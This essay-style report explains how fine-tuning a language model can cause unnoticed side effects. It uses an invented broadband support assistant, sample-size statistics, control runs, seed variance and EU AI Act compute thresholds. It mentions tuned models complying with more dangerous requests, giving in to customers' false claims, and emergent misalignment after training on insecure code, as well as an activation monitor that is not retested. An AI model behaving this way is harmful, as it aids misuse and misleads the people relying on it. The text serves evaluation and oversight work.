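| Reading the data shows what it will do | Testing for faults that the data does not contain | Advice to drive after drinking, learned from friendly cooking tips | A fixed set of behaviour tests, chosen without looking at the data |

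A developer can miss most of these effects by holding just one of the seven beliefs, that fine-tuning affects only the subject of the training data. To someone who believes this, nearly every check in the table looks pointless.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a broadband company wants an assistant that answers customers in the brief, friendly style of its support staff. A developer reads through the company's old support tickets, each with a customer's question and the staff's reply, and removes rude replies and promises the company can't keep. This leaves 5,000 tickets. The developer sets 500 aside for testing and trains a LoRA adapter on the other 4,500, starting from an open assistant with 8 billion parameters.

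On the 500 test tickets, staff judge 81 percent of the tuned model's replies good enough to send, up from 62 percent for the starting model. The developer also tries 50 questions of other kinds, sees nothing wrong, and launches the assistant.

This process is reasonable, and probably more careful than many. But nobody has checked whether the friendlier assistant gives in when a customer wrongly insists that their contract has ended. Nobody has tested whether it would help with a scam, because the tickets contain no such requests. Some customers write in Polish, but all the tickets and test questions are in English. The starting model could work out partial refunds, but hardly any of the test tickets check whether the friendlier assistant still can.

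The company also has a monitor that reads the model's middle-layer activations to detect abusive messages. The developer built it for the original model and doesn't retest it after fine-tuning because they think only the last layers have changed. They also think 50 extra questions are enough because the adapter is small and the tickets look clean.

### What 50 answers can show

Suppose the fine-tuning has given the assistant a fault that appears in 1 percent of its answers. If p is the rate of a fault and n the number of answers tested, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

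1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears in 1 percent of answers and the developer checks 50, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent, so the developer will probably miss it. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it, the developer needs to check 299 answers (ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, rounded up). If the assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, the fault will appear about 1,000 times a day.

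The same formula shows how high the fault rate could be after a clean test. The highest rate p that would still produce n clean answers at least 5 percent of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, that rate is roughly 3/n. After 50 answers without a fault, the true rate could still be about 6 percent, or 6,000 answers a day. After 300, it could still be 1 percent. It takes about 30,000 clean answers to show that a fault occurs in fewer than one answer in 10,000.

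These figures hold only if the test questions are a random sample of what customers will ask. Such a sample does little to reveal faults that appear only under certain prompts, as some kinds of emergent misalignment do. Developers can find such faults faster by choosing questions likely to provoke them, but then the failure rate in the test no longer predicts the number of failures per day.

The figures also hold only if someone recognises a bad answer. Developers often use another model to grade the answers, and these graders make mistakes. The grader that Fraser and colleagues used had scored 81 percent for agreement with human graders, on a measure that adjusts for chance. If a fault appears in 1 percent of answers and the grader wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones, about half of the flagged answers will be false alarms. A person therefore needs to read the flagged answers before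 anyone acts on the count.

### Comparing three models

Testing only the tuned model cannot show whether fine-tuning caused a fault, because the starting model may have had it already. Developers should therefore ask both models the same questions.

A matched control run helps find the cause. The developer trains another copy of the starting model with the same settings on the same 4,500 tickets, but replaces the staff's replies with ones the starting model wrote. Fraser and colleagues used this method with public datasets.

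Suppose the developer sends 300 dangerous requests to each model. The starting model complies with 12 of them (4 percent), the control with 15 (5 percent) and the tuned model with 30 (10 percent). For two rates p and q, each measured on n requests, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

The tuned model's compliance rate is 6 points (±4.1) higher than the starting model's and 5 points (±4.2) higher than the control's. The control differs from the starting model by only 1 point (±3.3), which could easily be chance. This suggests that the staff's replies caused most of the increase, so the developer should start by changing those. If the control had also risen to 10 percent, the training settings or the customers' questions would be more likely causes. With only 50 requests per model, the margin on the 6-point increase would have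 been 9.9 points, too wide to distinguish the increase from no change.

A developer who compares 20 behaviours in this way should expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed, so any apparent change is worth retesting with new questions. The margins also leave out variation between training runs. Safety scores can differ by several points between runs that are identical except for the random seed, so comparing one tuned model with one control is not quite enough.

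### Training runs that fail

Developers rarely publish how much their results vary between runs. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) looked for this information in the public descriptions of 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face. Only three descriptions included results from more than one run, and none gave a training failure rate.

The researchers then measured failure rates themselves. They trained nine models to detect made-up answers, using four amounts of training data, and repeated each of the 36 combinations 59 times with different seeds. A run failed if its accuracy, averaged over the true and made-up answers, was below 70 percent, where guessing would give 50. One combination averaged 88 percent across its 59 runs, but 12 of them failed, some with accuracy close to guessing. A failed detector may flag nothing, and its owner could wrongly conclude that there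 were no made-up answers to find.

BERT-base, a small model, never failed in 59 runs on the original task, but it failed in 20 of 29 when Choi and colleagues trained it the same way to check dialogue. Customers who apply a published training method to their own data face much the same risk.

The number of runs needed follows from the formula for test answers. If a developer will accept a failure rate of at most ε, and a chance of at most δ of wrongly approving a method that fails more often, the number of runs without a failure has to be at least

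ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε)

This gives 22 runs when both are 10 percent, 59 when both are 5 percent, and 459 when both are 1 percent.

Choi and colleagues measured failure at the trained task, mostly in models much smaller than a modern assistant. The same method would work for side effects if the developer counted a run as a failure when, for example, the model complied with more than 5 percent of dangerous requests. Twenty-two runs will be too many for some customers, although 59 short runs of a 14-billion-parameter model took the researchers only about 2.6 hours. Even three runs could show that results vary widely.

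### Who does the testing

A provider can test models that customers tune through its own service. OpenAI blocks tuned models that do badly on its safety tests, but it is closing its tuning service. Safety tests also would not show that the broadband assistant can no longer calculate refunds.

Choi and colleagues also point out that the provider of a hosted service sees every training run, including the discarded ones, while the customer sees only the finished model. If the provider trains five copies and delivers the only good one, the customer gets a working model but doesn't learn that the next update will probably fail.

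An organisation that deploys an open-weight model takes over responsibilities that include monitoring, safeguards against inappropriate content, and compliance with privacy and security rules, according to *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley. The non-profit Partnership on AI (2024) says that providers of closed models can monitor use more directly and may respond to misuse faster.

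In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft published *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, which gives companies some help with testing open models. According to Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), the guidance classifies the risks companies take on when deploying open-weight models and includes evaluations to measure them.

Scale AI, which sells AI training data, retrained NVIDIA's open Nemotron models to reduce four of these risks and tested them before and after. Its tests are a useful pattern for customers because they pair requests a model should refuse with similar ones it should answer. In one case, training lowered a model's risk score on 500 dangerous prompts from 25.8 to 15.3, but raised its refusals of similar but harmless prompts from 8 to 12.5 percent. Testing only the dangerous prompts would have missed that increase. Scale AI had an obvious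 reason to test refusals because it had set out to change them, but a company that trains on support tickets does not.

### Compute as a legal measure of change

Regulators also have to decide when tuning has changed a model enough for it to count as a new model. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks, but it does not say when someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one.

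The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat anyone who modifies a general-purpose AI model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that the most advanced models pose). The guidelines use compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, as an indication of such a change. A modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model classed as a systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

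The invented broadband company is far below this threshold. If its 4,500 tickets average 400 tokens each and the company trains on them three times, the model processes 5.4 million tokens. Suppose the original developer trained the same model on 15 trillion tokens. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the company would reach the threshold at about 5 trillion tokens, more than 900,000 times what it used.

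The European Commission gives several reasons for basing the threshold on compute. Companies can estimate compute fairly easily, and it reflects model size and the amount of data. The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change the model significantly and to use enough new data to make the duties on copyright and training-data summaries relevant. If the original model already poses a systemic risk, its provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effect of such a large modification. Setting the threshold relative to the original training compute also applies the same standard to large and small models.

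The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuning is deliberately exempt so that developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. Even developers whose modifications cross the compute threshold have to document only their own changes and data, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It also acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold, and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

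The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and governments had urged the Commission to update one of the fallback figures, the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, but that it had not committed to doing so.

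The main objection is that compute does not indicate how much a model's behaviour changes. Fine-tuning on only 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and that is not many more examples than the broadband company's tickets. CERRE (2025), a think tank on European regulation, makes the related criticism that the Act's compute thresholds for classifying models may quickly become a poor guide to risk as fine-tuning and small specialised models improve.

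The Commission's research centre published an outside study, though not as its official position. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the change in behaviour directly. One method scores the original and modified models on a few broad abilities and adds up the differences. Another compares their answers to individual questions. Their results can differ, because a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right both before and after fine-tuning may have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others.

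Pacchiardi and colleagues would accept compute as a substitute measure only if experiments first showed that it predicts how much fine-tuning changes a model. They doubt that a single rule would work for every method, since LoRA, for instance, uses less compute than full fine-tuning, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. They prefer to compare a model's broad abilities before and after fine-tuning. This would probably have missed the side effect in the models trained to sound warm, which made more factual errors but scored about as well as before on general knowledge. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that what a model tends to do can change while its abilities stay the same, and they leave this problem for later work.

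The threshold is still a defensible way to decide who must submit paperwork to the Commission. Lowering it enough to cover the broadband company would also bring in a huge number of small developers, most of whom would have to write documents rather than test for side effects. But a company would be mistaken to conclude that its model behaves much as before because the law does not treat it as new.

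Mistaken beliefs about fine-tuning also appear in legal analysis. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system takes on the provider's duties. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that companies might adjust a model's prompts instead of fine-tuning it, to argue that the modification was not substantial. It defines fine-tuning as "training the last layer of a neural network". A lawyer who relied on that definition could seriously underestimate how much of the model a client had changed.
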